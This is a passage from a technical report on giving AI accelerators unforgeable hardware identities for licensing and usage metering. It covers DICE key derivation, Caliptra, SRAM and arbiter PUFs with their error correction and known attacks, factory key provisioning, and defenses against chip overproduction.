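A legitimate firmware update also changes the key. The chip doesn't have to go back to the factory, because the loader issues a certificate for the new key and the authority can follow the certificate chain back to the same identity. But the new firmware must verify records that the old firmware signed. If chip 4417's running total is in flash memory, the new version must check its signature with the old public key before carrying it over, or someone could use an update to reset the meter.

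DICE measures the code only when the chip loads it, so it can't detect what happens afterward. If a bug in approved metering firmware lets the owner take control of it while it is running, the owner can sign false reports with the approved key. A bug that leaks the loader's secret, S₁, is worse, because anyone who knows that S₁ is 4384 can compute the key for any metering firmware, including the approved version. The manufacturer can recover by replacing the loader, which changes S₁, as long as the authority then rejects keys from the old loader. If S₀ leaks, no firmware update can help, because S₀ is permanent.

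### Caliptra

AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia established Caliptra in 2022 as an open-source design for a root of trust, the small part of a chip that starts first and that every later check depends on. Microsoft's announcement, *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security*, describes it as a block for manufacturers to build into CPUs, GPUs and accelerators.

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification uses DICE. Caliptra keeps its secret encrypted in the fuses, and CHIPS Alliance documentation for its boot code gives the length as 512 bits. At each cold start, the hardware decrypts the secret, derives the first identity from it and immediately clears the secret. The resulting private keys stay in a locked "key vault", where software can sign with them but can't read them.

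A Caliptra chip has a chain of identities:

- The initial device identity (IDevID) comes from the fused secret alone, so it stays the same for the life of the chip.
- The local device identity (LDevID) also depends on two 16-byte values that the owner can burn in after delivery.
- The first firmware's key also depends on that firmware's hash and on the chip's security state, including whether debugging is open.
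- The main firmware's key also depends on the main firmware's hash.

The manufacturer signs the certificate for the chip's initial identity. The certificate expires on December 31, 9999, and contains a serial number computed from the chip's public key. Copying that number to another chip is therefore useless without the private key.

The local identity protects a buyer against someone who copied the fused secret before delivery. Once the buyer burns in new values, the old secret is no longer enough to compute the chip's later keys. In a licensing scheme, an inspector could burn in these values when a chip is installed, without the owner ever seeing them. CHIPS Alliance cautions that the first registration needs separate protection, because a thief with the fused secret can vouch for a forged local identity. The authority would also have to identify chips by their initial identity. Otherwise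 an owner could burn in a new value and present the same chip as a new one.

Caliptra's certificates carry two signatures, one using ECDSA, a common elliptic-curve method, and one using ML-DSA-87, a newer method meant to resist quantum computers. If the verifier requires both, a forger has to break both. Petrie's quantum-resistant blocks rely on shared keys, whereas with ML-DSA the authority needs only public keys. An ML-DSA-87 signature takes 4,627 bytes, compared with 96 for this version of ECDSA, but a weekly report with both signatures would still be only a few kilobytes.

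The design is small compared with an accelerator. *Caliptra 2.1*, a Microsoft blog post (Bryankel, 2025), reports that the complete subsystem uses 1,640,145 logic gates, about 62 percent of them for cryptography and key handling. At four transistors per gate, that is about 6.6 million transistors, less than 0.01 percent of an H100's total.

It is harder to find out which accelerators contain Caliptra. Bryankel reports "broad adoption" but doesn't name any chips. CHIPS Alliance (2026) lists talks on Caliptra by engineers from AMD, Google, Intel, Marvell, Microsoft and Nvidia for an industry meeting in October 2026, but doesn't name an accelerator that ships with it. AMD's (2026) announcement of its MI400 GPUs mentions secure boot and "hardware-based protections" but not Caliptra. A company's support for the project therefore doesn't show that a particular accelerator contains it, and an authority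 would need the manufacturer to confirm this for each model.

### Choosing what to burn

A designer can burn a finished private key into the chip's fuses, as Nvidia does with the H100's identity key, or a random secret from which the chip computes its keys, as in Caliptra. A finished key is simpler because the chip can use it directly, but it works with only one signature method, and some private keys are long. In its usual expanded form, an ML-DSA-87 private key takes 4,896 bytes, which would need more than 39,000 fuses. Caliptra derives both its ECDSA and its ML-DSA keys from a 512-bit secret. The random secret is the better choice for a metered accelerator that should stay in use through a change of signature method. However, the derivation circuits must be correct from the start, since a mistake could weaken every key the chip makes.

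The fuses can hold the secret in plain or encrypted form. An attacker who reads an encrypted secret also needs the decryption key, which in Caliptra is part of the circuit design and shared by a whole class of chips. CHIPS Alliance lists the encryption as a defense against tampering in the factory and on the path from the fuses to the root of trust. An attacker who learned the shared key from one chip would still have to read the fuses of every other chip separately. Encryption is therefore a useful second barrier, but it can't replace a separate secret for each chip.

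The designer must also decide how many keys to derive. A single key for everything takes the least work, but it ties together jobs that the authority may want to keep apart. Suppose chip 4417 uses one key both for usage reports and to prove to customers that their data is safe. If a flaw in the metering firmware exposes the key, the authority has to revoke it, and customers lose their proof as well. With DICE, the chip can make more keys at almost no cost by mixing a label into the secret:

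- Reporting key: from HMAC(S₂, "usage report")
- Customer key: from HMAC(S₂, "customer attestation")

Learning one of these keys doesn't reveal the other, but firmware that holds S₂ can compute both. To limit the damage from a firmware flaw, the chip therefore has to run the two jobs in separate firmware and give each only its own key. If a flaw exposes a key that depends on firmware, an update can replace it, but a fused identity key is permanent, so the chip should use the identity key as little as possible. The H100 uses its identity key to sign the attestation key's certificate and uses the attestation key for routine work.

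### Why chips must not share a secret

Each chip needs its own secret, although putting one secret into every chip of a model would be cheaper because the factory could skip the individual keys and certificates. If chip 4418 had the same secret as chip 4417, 4821, the same firmware would give both chips the same S₂, and the authority couldn't tell them apart or cut off just one.

A shared secret also makes extraction much more worthwhile. Suppose extracting a secret from one chip costs $1 million, and a company has 100,000 chips of that model. Extracting a different secret from every chip would cost $100 billion at that price, while extracting one secret shared by all of them would cost $1 million, or $10 per chip.

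Two chips can also get the same secret through a mistake or fraud at the factory. CHIPS Alliance tells manufacturers to consider whether the equipment that writes Caliptra's fuses could put the same encrypted secret into several devices. Since all chips of a class use the same decryption key, those devices would decrypt it to the same value and have the same identity. A dishonest worker could therefore make clones without learning the secret. A different decryption key for each chip would prevent this, but the chip would have to store that key safely too, unless it could regenerate it from physical variations in its own silicon.

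## Generating the secret from variations in the silicon

Two chips of the same design are never exactly alike. A transistor may switch slightly sooner on one than on the other, and the manufacturer cannot control or copy the difference. A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit that turns such differences into bits. A chip with a PUF can regenerate its secret each time it starts instead of storing it in fuses. It can then use that secret as S₀ in a DICE chain without changing the later steps.

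### The first silicon PUFs

*Silicon Physical Random Functions* (Gassend, Clarke and colleagues, 2002) introduced the idea for ordinary chips. It defined a PUF as a physical device that maps challenges (inputs) to responses (outputs) and is easy to evaluate but hard to characterize. Hard to characterize means that someone who has made a feasible number of measurements, and no longer has the device, knows almost nothing about its response to a new, random challenge.

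Researchers tested whether chips differ enough to be told apart by loading an identical circuit into several programmable chips. The circuit contained loops in which a signal circulated continuously, and the researchers counted its laps. Warming a chip from 25 to 50 °C changed a loop's speed by 50,000 parts per million, enough to hide the differences between chips. When they divided one loop's speed by another's on the same chip, the effect of heat fell to 100 parts per million, while the ratio still varied between chips by 5,000 to 30,000 parts per million. They estimated that each ratio yields 3.3 bits, so ten could distinguish about 10 billion chips.

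The uses they proposed already included licensing software to run only on a particular processor and certifying that a particular chip had carried out a computation.

### One key or many responses

Researchers have since proposed more than 40 kinds of PUF. Two of them show the main choice a designer faces.

An SRAM PUF uses static random-access memory, the fast memory found in nearly every chip. Each memory cell contains two inverters connected in a loop, which can settle into either of two states, 0 or 1. In a perfectly symmetrical cell, the state at power-on would be random, but small mismatches between the transistors make most cells settle the same way every time. The memory therefore starts with a pattern that is nearly the same at each power-on but different on every chip. The chip computes a key from this pattern, which never leaves the chip. Engineers call this a "weak" PUF because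 it has few responses, not because it is insecure.

An arbiter PUF sends two signals racing through a row of stages. Each bit of the challenge sets whether one stage passes the signals straight through or swaps their paths. A latch at the end outputs 1 or 0 depending on which signal arrives first. With 64 stages there are 2^64 (about 1.8 × 10^19) possible challenges, which makes this a "strong" PUF. An authority could record some challenges and responses before the chip leaves the factory, then later send one of those challenges and compare the chip's response with the recorded one.

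This works poorly for licensing. Gassend and colleagues point out that the authority must keep its list secret and can use each recorded pair only once, because an eavesdropper could repeat the answer. Each response is a single bit, so a useful check might take 100 challenges, and weekly checks over five years would use up 26,000 recorded responses per chip. A response also doesn't sign the usage report it comes with, so the owner could attach it to a false one. With an SRAM PUF, the chip can derive an ordinary private key and sign its reports, and the authority stores only the public key.

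(Ordinary software can also measure small differences between finished GPUs, which may help to recognize a chip but doesn't give it a secret key.)

### Measuring the quality of a start-up pattern

Uniqueness is the share of bits that differ between two chips, ideally 50 percent. Repeatability depends on the share of bits that differ between two start-ups of the same chip, ideally zero. Min-entropy measures how hard the bits are to guess. If the more likely value of a cell has probability p, the cell's min-entropy is −log₂ p. A cell that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 provides one bit, while a cell that an attacker can guess correctly three times out of four provides 0.415 bits.

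Zeinzinger, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems*, tested 14 boards of each of two closely related microcontrollers. They made a reference pattern for each board at 25 °C and counted how many bits differed from it later:

| Microcontroller | At 10 °C | At 25 °C | At 50 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| F401RE | 5.29% | 3.87% | 5.35% |
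| F446RE | 6.79% | 4.24% | 7.72% |

The worst F446RE reading at 50 °C had 11.4 percent errors, but the F446RE had slightly better uniqueness than the other model, close to the ideal. The two models differ even though they come from the same product family, so a designer has to test each model rather than assume that similar memories will behave alike.

Those microcontrollers have much larger transistors than an AI accelerator does. A more relevant 2022 study, *Reliability analysis of FinFET based SRAM PUFs*, found low noise in 16, 14 and 7 nanometer memories and only a marginal effect from temperature.

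Age is a bigger concern. *Modeling and Analysis of Aging Impact on SRAM PUFs* (Masoumian, Maes and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements of four 14-nanometer memories on two boards. When new, they had error rates of 4 to 6 percent. After 18 weeks at 75 °C, equivalent to about half a year of normal aging, the rates were still below 13 percent but had risen by about one percentage point a month. The test was harsh because every cell held its start-up value throughout, which wears the transistors that produced that value and makes the cell more evenly balanced.

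The remedy is to overwrite each cell after start-up with the opposite of its initial value, so that wear strengthens the cell's original tendency. In a simulation covering about three years, this reduced the share of cells needing correction from 17.5 to 4.5 percent. The remedy matters for an accelerator, which may run hot for years with few restarts. But anyone who reads the opposite values can derive the secret as easily as from the originals, so only the security circuit should be able to read that memory.

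The less entropy each cell provides, the more cells a key needs. Imam, Zafar and Munir (2026), in *DUFT*, estimated a memory's min-entropy and error rate by experiment and used them to calculate how much of the memory to read. If each cell provided 0.415 bits, as in the example above, a 256-bit secret would need about 620 cells, before allowing for any information that the error correction reveals.

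### Turning a noisy pattern into a key

A private key with one wrong bit is useless, so the chip must correct every error before using the pattern. The usual method is a fuzzy extractor. Dodis, Reyzin and Smith defined it in *Fuzzy Extractors* as a pair of procedures. "Generate" takes a first reading and produces a key and helper data. "Reproduce" takes a later, slightly different reading and the helper data, and returns the same key. The helper data can be public, because the key still looks random to anyone who has that data.

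*On Error Correction for Physical Unclonable Functions* (2015) describes a common version, the code-offset construction, which uses an error-correcting code. Such a code is a set of bit strings, called codewords, that differ enough from one another for a decoder to recover the right one even if some bits are wrong.

1. At enrollment, normally in the factory, the chip reads its cells (r) and picks a random codeword (c).
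2. It combines the two with XOR, which gives 0 where the bits match and 1 where they differ. It stores the result (e) as helper data and discards c.
3. At a later start, it reads the cells again (r′) and combines this reading with e. The result is c with a few wrong bits.
4. The decoder corrects those bits. Combining c with e gives back the original reading, r.
5. The chip hashes r to get its key.

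The simplest code repeats a bit. Suppose five cells on chip 4417 start as 10110 and the chip picks the codeword 11111. The helper data is 01001. At the next start, the third cell is wrong and the reading is 10010. Combining it with the helper data gives 11011. Most of these bits are 1, so the codeword must have been 11111, and combining 11111 with the helper data gives 10110 again.

If somebody copies chip 4417's helper data to chip 4418, about half of 4418's cells will have different values from 4417's. The decoder will find the wrong codewords, and 4418 will generate a different key. Synopsys, which sells SRAM PUF designs, therefore lets customers store the helper data outside the chip.

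### Why designers add a second code

Suppose 10 percent of cells give the wrong value at start-up, and the chip spreads each of 256 key bits over 15 cells. A majority vote fails if at least eight of the 15 are wrong. The probability of this is the sum of C(15, i) × 0.1^i × 0.9^(15−i) for i from 8 to 15, where C(15, i) is the number of ways to choose i cells from 15. This comes to 3.4 in 100,000. With 256 votes, about 0.9 percent of start-ups produce a wrong key. If a data center restarted 10,000 accelerators, about 86 would have the wrong identity key until the next attempt.

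This is an average, and some cells are much less stable than others, so a chip with several unstable cells in the same group would fail repeatedly.

Adding a second code corrects errors with fewer cells than adding more repetition. The Golay code turns 12 bits into a 24-bit block and can correct up to three errors in it. A 256-bit key needs 22 blocks, or 528 bits. With seven cells per bit, the majority vote on a bit is wrong 0.27 percent of the time, and a start-up fails only if four or more votes in the same block are wrong.

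| Arrangement | Cells | Start-ups that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 15 cells per bit, no second code | 3,840 | 1 in 117 |
| 7 cells per bit, plus Golay code | 3,696 | 1 in 80,000 |
| 15 cells per bit, plus Golay code | 7,920 | 3 in 10 trillion |

The last arrangement takes less than a kilobyte of memory and would meet the average failure rate Synopsys gives for its own design, which is under one in a trillion. The margin matters because errors can increase as a chip ages. If they rise from 10 to 13 percent, the failure rate in the second row grows from 1 in 80,000 to about 1 in 1,800.

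Zeinzinger and colleagues' fuzzy extractor, which used a different construction, could correct 5 wrong bits in 128. That was enough at 25 °C but too little at 10 and 50 °C, where the extractor failed. When they raised the tolerance to 8 bits, it worked at all three temperatures.

Designers can also identify unstable cells at enrollment and ignore them. *High-Density and Low-Power PUF Designs in 5nm* (Kudva, Sinangil and colleagues, 2024) reported that this cut errors by factors of 23 and 39 in two designs. Cells that pass the enrollment test may still change later. *SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function using Lightweight Hamming-Code Fuzzy Extractor for Energy Harvesting* (2025) found that five hours of continuous operation could flip two of the selected bits at one setting.

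### How helper data can leak the secret

In the five-cell example, anyone who sees the helper data 01001 knows that the cells read either 10110 or 01001. If 0 and 1 are equally common, both readings are equally likely and the secret bit is safe. But if 70 percent of the memory's cells start as 1, 10110 is the right guess 70 percent of the time, because it has one more 1 than the alternative.

Repetition makes this worse. With 15 cells per bit and the same bias, an attacker who always guesses the pattern with more 1s is right 95 percent of the time. The chance of guessing all 256 bits in one attempt is 0.95^256, or about 1 in 500,000, instead of 1 in 2^256. An ordinary computer could find such a key quickly, without touching the chip's silicon.

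*PUF for the Commons* (2023) calculated the entropy loss for a real memory and a Golay code protecting a 192-bit secret. The secret kept 182 bits of entropy with no repetition, but only 82 when each bit was repeated 13 times. A designer has to start with a longer secret or use less biased memory, and should calculate the remaining entropy for the exact code the chip will use.

An owner who controls the storage for a chip's helper data can also alter the data and watch whether the chip still starts. *Robust and Reusable Fuzzy Extractors for Low-entropy Rate Randomness Sources* (2024) addresses this with helper data that reveals any alteration. It also covers repeated enrollment, where several sets of helper data from the same cells could together reveal more about the secret than a single set does.

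### Learning to imitate an arbiter PUF

Gassend and colleagues argued in 2002 that modeling was the most plausible attack on their PUFs, but that it would be hard. *Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions* (Rührmair, Sehnke and colleagues, 2010) showed that it was easy for several designs. Srinivas Devadas co-wrote both papers.

A machine-learning program trained on 2,555 challenge-response pairs from a simulated 64-stage arbiter PUF correctly predicted 99 percent of new responses. Training took 0.13 seconds on a computer worth less than 1,000 euros. With 640 pairs, the program reached 95 percent, which is about how reliably a real arbiter PUF repeats its own responses when the temperature and voltage change, so an authority that tolerated a genuine chip's errors would have to accept the imitation too.

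The attack works because the delays in the stages add up, so the response depends only on whether a sum of 65 numbers is positive or negative. Manufacturing fixes the size of each number, and the challenge changes only their signs, so all 1.8 × 10^19 responses follow from 65 unknowns. Adding stages barely helps, because doubling them means the attacker needs only about twice as many challenge-response pairs.

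One defense was to run several arbiter PUFs side by side and combine their outputs with XOR. Using six raised the requirement for an attack to 200,000 challenge-response pairs and 31 hours of training. But each extra PUF adds its own errors, so designers can't combine many. Rührmair, Sölter and colleagues later extended the attacks to measurements from real chips in *PUF Modeling Attacks on Simulated and Silicon Data*. Others proposed the interpose PUF in 2018 to resist machine learning, but attackers found a way to model it too. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) reports that neural networks have greatly extended the practical attacks on all these designs, and concludes that a large number of challenges is not evidence of security.

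A stronger defense is to hash the responses before they leave the chip. Rührmair and colleagues accept that this stops modeling attacks unless the attacker can probe signals inside the chip. But the chip must first correct errors in the responses, so an arbiter PUF then needs the same machinery as an SRAM PUF.

Imam and colleagues read an SRAM PUF at a long, secret sequence of addresses and hash the results, which gives it many possible challenges. They want to avoid public-key cryptography on very small devices, but an accelerator can run it.

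### Copying an SRAM PUF

An SRAM PUF with a single pattern has no other responses to predict, so modeling doesn't apply and an attacker has to get the pattern itself.

Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues edited a chip's circuits to make a physical copy of their test SRAM PUF, and the copy gave an identical response (*Cloning Physically Unclonable Functions*, 2013). Oren, Sadeghi and Wachsmann reported a cloning attack that did not require opening the chip, validated it against two 65-nanometer designs and proposed countermeasures (*On the effectiveness of the remanence decay side-channel to clone memory-based PUFs*, 2013).

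So "unclonable" means only that a manufacturer can't deliberately produce two chips with the same natural variations, not that nobody can copy the result. Cheating a licensing authority doesn't even require a physical copy, because an emulator with the extracted private key can sign reports as well as the original chip can.

Supporters of PUFs have also claimed that opening the chip would disturb the variations and destroy the key. Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues, in *Physical Vulnerabilities of Physically Unclonable Functions*, found little support for this in SRAM PUFs, which kept their patterns even after up to 99 percent of the chip's thickness was removed. Manufacturers want a PUF that produces the same output despite heat, voltage changes and age, and this robustness makes it less likely to react to tampering. The paper suggests PUFs that measure the chip's surroundings. In a coating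 PUF, for example, the secret depends on a protective layer, so damaging the layer changes the secret.

These experiments used older chips, with features many times larger than an accelerator's. They refute the general claim that nobody can copy a PUF, but they don't show how much it would cost to copy one on a modern accelerator.

### PUFs compared with fuses

| | Secret in fuses | Secret from an SRAM PUF |
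|---|---|---|
| Power off | The secret stays in the fuses | No key exists, though the mismatches that produce it remain |
| Power on | The key exists in digital form | The key exists in digital form |
| Reading the secret | Direct | Requires helper data and error correction |
| Aging | Little effect | More errors, so the design needs a margin |
| Source of the secret | The factory may choose it and could keep a copy | The silicon, though the factory could read it if the design allows |
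| Same secret in two chips | Possible through a mistake or fraud | Extremely unlikely |
| Restarting | Works after any reset | The memory has to lose power first |
| Proof of who made the chip | Requires a certificate | Requires a certificate |

The main advantage of a PUF, shown in the first row, is that someone who opens an unpowered chip finds no fuses that store the key. This would help a lot against a thief who had only a dead chip. But the owner of a licensed accelerator can turn it on at any time, and the key must then be present in the circuits that sign with it. According to *Feasibly clonable functions* (2013), SRAM PUFs improve only marginally on conventional key storage, because standard failure-analysis equipment can recover the whole pattern.

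On the microcontrollers that Zeinzinger and colleagues tested, an ordinary reset leaves the memory powered, so it keeps its old contents and the start-up pattern does not reappear. An accelerator would need a way to cut power to that block of memory separately.

A PUF also does not prove a chip's origin. Anyone can build a device with an SRAM PUF and derive a working key from it, so a genuine chip still needs the manufacturer's certificate.

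A designer can combine the two methods by using a PUF key to encrypt the secret in the fuses, so that an attacker needs both the fuse contents and the PUF key. This also prevents a factory from fraudulently giving several chips the same secret by burning one encrypted value into all of them, because each chip's PUF key decrypts that value to a different secret. For a metered accelerator, the combination is better than either method alone, provided that the PUF's error correction has enough margin for years of hot, continuous use.

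### Which chips have them

PUFs are a mature product. *SRAM PUF*, a 2024 article by Bijnens and van der Leest for Synopsys, puts the number of devices with SRAM PUFs in the hundreds of millions, including small sensors and microcontrollers. NXP announced a PUF for its SmartMX2 smart-card chips in 2013. Some programmable chips, such as Xilinx's Zynq UltraScale+ and Altera's Stratix 10, also have PUFs.

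No public documentation appears to show that a leading data-center GPU derives its identity key from a PUF. Nvidia describes a fused key in the H100, and the Caliptra specification also starts from a secret stored in fuses. The manufacturing process is probably not the obstacle, given the results at 7 and 5 nanometers. But there is no published evidence of how reliably a PUF works inside a large accelerator after years at high temperature, and a manufacturer would need to collect that evidence before making a chip's license depend on a PUF.

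## Creating and certifying keys at the factory

Provisioning is the factory process that gives a chip its identity key and certificate. The certificate shows only that the manufacturer vouched for a public key. Whether the matching private key is inside a real accelerator, and whether anyone else has a copy, depends on provisioning.

Most companies that design accelerators do not make them. A foundry produces the silicon wafers, a packaging and test company often turns them into finished chips, and another company mounts the chips on boards. OpenTitan, an open-source design for security chips, assumes that neither the foundry nor the packaging company can keep a secret. On the factory floor, secrets exist only in the chip and in a provisioning machine connected to a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that signs with a key without revealing it. OpenTitan also assumes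 that the foundry and the packaging company do not conspire to defeat the check that a chip is genuine.

### From wafer to server

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* sets out the steps for chips that contain Caliptra. Each chip keeps a life-cycle state in its fuses, so it can move forward but never back, and the state determines which circuits the test equipment can reach. The guide leaves out packaging and board assembly. With those added, chip 4417 would go through seven steps:

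1. Wafer test. A wafer holds about 60 accelerator-sized dies (a die is the piece of silicon that becomes one chip). Each die starts in a "raw" state, with every fuse at 0 and almost all test access closed. The tester opens it with a password that is part of the circuit design, checks that it works and burns in more passwords for later steps. The tester can also burn in a permanent ID, such as the 256-bit number in OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys*, half of which records the hardware's origin.
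2. Packaging. The packaging company cuts up the wafer and mounts each good die in a package with its memory. It records which die went into which package.
3. Creating the secret. At final test, the tester uses a password to move the chip into its manufacturing state. It then has Caliptra's programming sequence burn in the chip's unique secret, and locks those fuses against further writing.
4. Reading out the public key. The chip computes its identity key pair from the secret and outputs a certificate request containing the public key. It attaches an HMAC, which a device without the right key cannot produce.
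5. Signing. The tester passes the request to an HSM on an isolated network. The HSM checks the HMAC and signs the certificate.
6. Locking test access. The tester moves the chip into its production state, which closes the test port to everything except the life-cycle controller. To debug the chip later, an engineer needs a signature that matches a public key in its fuses.
7. Board assembly. The board maker mounts the package and stores the certificate in the board's memory. It then sends the finished board a nonce, checks the signed reply, and records the chip's ID beside the serial numbers of the board and server.

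Burning in the secret after wafer test keeps it out of most of the scrap. If 20,000 of 120,000 dies fail at step 1, none of them contains a secret. But the chip is exposed between steps 3 and 6, because in the manufacturing state a password can still reopen debugging access to its security core. The factory should therefore do steps 3 to 6 in one session at one test station.

CHIPS Alliance does not require any of this, even for chips that carry the Caliptra trademark. A licensing authority would have to inspect the factory's actual process.

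### Who signs the certificate

*Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem*, by Trippel, Munjal and colleagues, describes arrangements for three kinds of business. A company that builds chips for its own use runs the whole process. A manufacturer that builds chips for one customer burns in the secrets and sends the certificate requests securely to the customer, who signs them when the chips arrive. A manufacturer that sells chips on the open market signs the requests itself.

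A licensing authority could take the customer's role and sign each certificate only after its inspector has seen the chip, so a dishonest factory could not certify emulators by itself. But the authority would need inspectors wherever chips arrive, and the chips would travel there uncertified. A cheaper arrangement is for the manufacturer to sign certificates at the factory and for the authority to register each chip only after checking the factory's records.

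### Rejected and returned parts

A chip can move into the scrap state from any other state, without a password. Its hardware then erases the secrets in its fuses by burning the remaining 0s to 1s. A chip too damaged to do this may still contain a readable secret, so the factory should grind it up and record its ID.

To find out why a returned chip failed, engineers move it into a return state that reopens almost all test access. CHIPS Alliance treats this as the end of the chip's working life, and the authority should cancel the chip's certificate before the move.

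A customer might send back a dummy with chip 4417's label, receive a replacement and keep the real chip running. To prevent this, the manufacturer should read the ID from the silicon instead of the label. If the returned chip still works, the manufacturer should also have it sign a fresh nonce.

### The danger of making keys outside the chip

The secret in step 3 can come from the chip's own random number generator, or the factory can generate it on another machine and copy it into the chip, which engineers call injection.

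Apple says the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor in its devices, generates its own key, which stays with the device for life, and that the factory collects only the public half. Nvidia appears to inject keys into the H100 instead. Nertney says Nvidia destroys all other copies of each private key, which implies that such copies exist for a time. Outsiders cannot confirm that all of them were destroyed.

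SIM cards show why those copies matter. Each card shares a secret key with the phone company's network, so the card maker has to send the phone company a copy. In February 2015, The Intercept reported that American and British spies had hacked the internal network of Gemalto, the world's largest SIM card maker, and stolen keys. Statewatch's *NSA-GCHQ* (2015) quotes the report, which relied on documents from the whistleblower Edward Snowden.

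Gemalto (2015) replied six days later. It accepted that the two countries' agencies had probably carried out an operation, but found that the intruders had reached only its office networks, where it did not store keys. It wrote that the agencies had aimed to intercept keys on their way between card makers and phone companies. It concluded that a massive theft was impossible because it already sent keys through a secure system, with rare exceptions. It added that SIM makers accounted for only 38 of the 1,719 key exchanges in one leaked table, and that it had never sold cards to the Somali phone company that reportedly lost 300,000 keys.

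Gemalto stood to benefit from this conclusion, and six days is a short time to rule out a theft from 2010 or 2011. But in both accounts, the agencies targeted stored or transmitted copies of the keys, which is far easier than attacking millions of cards one at a time. An accelerator's private key never has to leave the chip, because the authority needs only the public key. Petrie's shared-key blocks would reintroduce the risk of stolen copies, because the authority would need a copy of every secret.

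A rule against injecting keys is not enough by itself. The manufacturer of Estonia's identity cards was supposed to have each card generate its own private key. *Estonian Electronic Identity Card* (Parsovs, 2020) found that the manufacturer had generated some keys outside the chip and had in several cases put the same private key on different people's cards, so the holders could impersonate each other. Postimees' *New ID-card fault could have been intentional* reported that keys were generated outside the chip for more than 70,000 cards, to avoid long queues. The manufacturer denied wrongdoing.

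Parsovs found all this by analyzing the certificates in a public repository. A licensing authority can run the simplest of these checks on its own registry by looking for chips that share a public key.

### The danger of weak keys made on the chip

If a chip generates its own secret key and the key never leaves the chip, a flaw in how the key is generated can go unnoticed for years. In *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017), Nemec, Sys and colleagues revealed such a flaw, now known as ROCA, in a software library for security chips made by Infineon.

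The library generated keys for RSA, a signature method whose private key consists of two large prime numbers. Probably to save time, it built the primes with a formula that gave them too little randomness. In a 512-bit key, each 256-bit prime had only 99 bits of randomness. For 2048-bit keys, the most common length at the time, anyone who had the public key could compute the private key without physical access to the chip. This would take less than 100 years on a single processor core, or just over five weeks at worst on 1,000 cores.

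The flaw had existed since at least 2012, in devices that had passed two well-known security certifications. The library came only in compiled form, even for certification. The researchers found the pattern by studying the statistics of large numbers of keys.

The Estonian Information System Authority reported in *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) that the vulnerability affected 800,000 Estonian identity cards and at least a billion chips worldwide. CERT-EU, which handles computer security for EU institutions, put the number of cards at 760,000. Estonians could renew their certificates from home with a card reader. The Estonian authority notes that the country would have fared much worse if the cards' firmware had not contained several cryptographic libraries.

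Other certified cards have had faulty random number generators, which were not involved in ROCA. *Factoring RSA Keys from Certified Smart Cards* reports that researchers recovered 184 secret keys because the cards had generated their primes with bad randomness.

Caliptra's signature methods do not use secret primes, so ROCA itself could not occur there. A poor random number generator still could. The designer can protect against it by having the chip combine two random numbers, one of its own and one from the HSM:

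secret = HMAC(chip's number, HSM's number)

To compute a chip's secret, a thief must both copy the HSM's number and guess the chip's number. For a metered accelerator, this is better than relying on either number alone, and it adds only one hash to the test.

Checking the registry for duplicate public keys can expose a very bad random number generator, but not a moderately bad one. If the secrets of 100,000 chips had only 32 bits of randomness each, the expected number of matching pairs would be about 100,000² / (2 × 2^32), or 1.2, so an auditor would probably find at least one duplicate. With 64 bits, which is still too little for a key that has to last for years, the expected number falls to about 3 in 10 billion. Finding no duplicates is therefore only weak evidence that the generator is good, and the authority should also have experts examine the generator's design and test its raw output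 before the factory locks the chips.

### Giving each factory its own signing key

The HSM at the factory needs a signing key, and somebody could steal or misuse it. Nvidia has published the certificate hierarchy it uses for its network switches, each of which contains a trusted platform module (TPM), a small security chip. Nvidia's *TPM Certificates* (2026) lists these keys:

| Key | Where Nvidia keeps or uses it | Who certifies it |
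|---|---|---|
| Root | A central key service | Itself |
| Intermediate | Nvidia's headquarters | Root |
| Provisioning facility | The factory that certifies the devices | Intermediate |
| Attestation | Inside each switch's TPM | Provisioning facility |
| Endorsement | Inside each switch's TPM | The TPM's manufacturer |

The factory never handles the root key or the intermediate key, and each facility signs with its own key. Suppose facilities A, B and C have each certified 100,000 devices, and a thief steals B's key. The thief can now certify any number of false devices, but their certificates will all list B as the issuer. Headquarters can revoke B's certificate and give the facility a new key without affecting the 200,000 devices from A and C. If the three facilities had shared one key, all 300,000 devices would have needed new certificates.

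The 100,000 genuine devices from B still lose their certificates. To reduce that number, headquarters can replace each facility's key every month, which leaves about 8,300 devices per key. It can also keep its own list of every certificate the facility issued. If the list is complete up to the day before the theft, the authority can keep accepting the listed certificates and reject the rest.

Separate keys help less against an employee who uses the HSM to sign false requests without stealing anything. The resulting certificates look the same as real ones and may go onto headquarters' list too. One defense is a quota, where headquarters allows the HSM to make, say, 10,000 signatures and allows more only after the factory has accounted for those.

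The endorsement key is a second source of evidence because a different company certifies it. It can only decrypt, and Nvidia uses it to prove possession of the TPM. A verifier can encrypt a random number so that only the TPM with that key can recover it. If the verifier requires this test as well as the attestation certificate, a thief who has only facility B's key cannot pass off a laptop as a switch. An accelerator could offer the same protection with one identity key from its designer and another from an independent supplier.

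### Extra chips and hardware metering

A foundry that receives an order for 2,000 wafers could make 2,010 and sell the chips from the extra ten itself. At 60 dies per wafer, that is up to 600 accelerators the designer does not know about. Each can have its own secret, so they are not clones, and they compute as well as the chips from the official order.

Researchers have worked on this problem since 2001, when Farinaz Koushanfar and Gang Qu proposed "hardware metering". They gave each chip a distinct identity, so that a designer who found chips with duplicate or unregistered identities would know the foundry had made extras. This could expose overproduction but not stop the extra chips from working. In 2007, Yousra Alkabani and Koushanfar described an active version, in which each chip starts in a locked state that depends on variations in its silicon, and only the designer can work out how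 to unlock it.

The best-known scheme is EPIC (Ending Piracy of Integrated Circuits), which Jarrod Roy, Koushanfar and Igor Markov published in 2008. It works as follows:

1. The designer inserts extra XOR gates into the circuit, each controlled by one bit of a secret unlocking key. A wrong bit inverts a signal, so the chip gives wrong results. The designer also wires in a public key.
2. When the foundry first turns on a chip, the chip generates its own key pair and burns it into its fuses.
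3. The foundry sends the chip's public key to the designer, who adds it to a list.
4. The designer encrypts the unlocking key so that only this chip can read it, and signs the result.
5. The chip checks the signature, decrypts the unlocking key and starts working correctly.

The foundry has to ask the designer about every chip, and the designer can stop answering after the agreed number.

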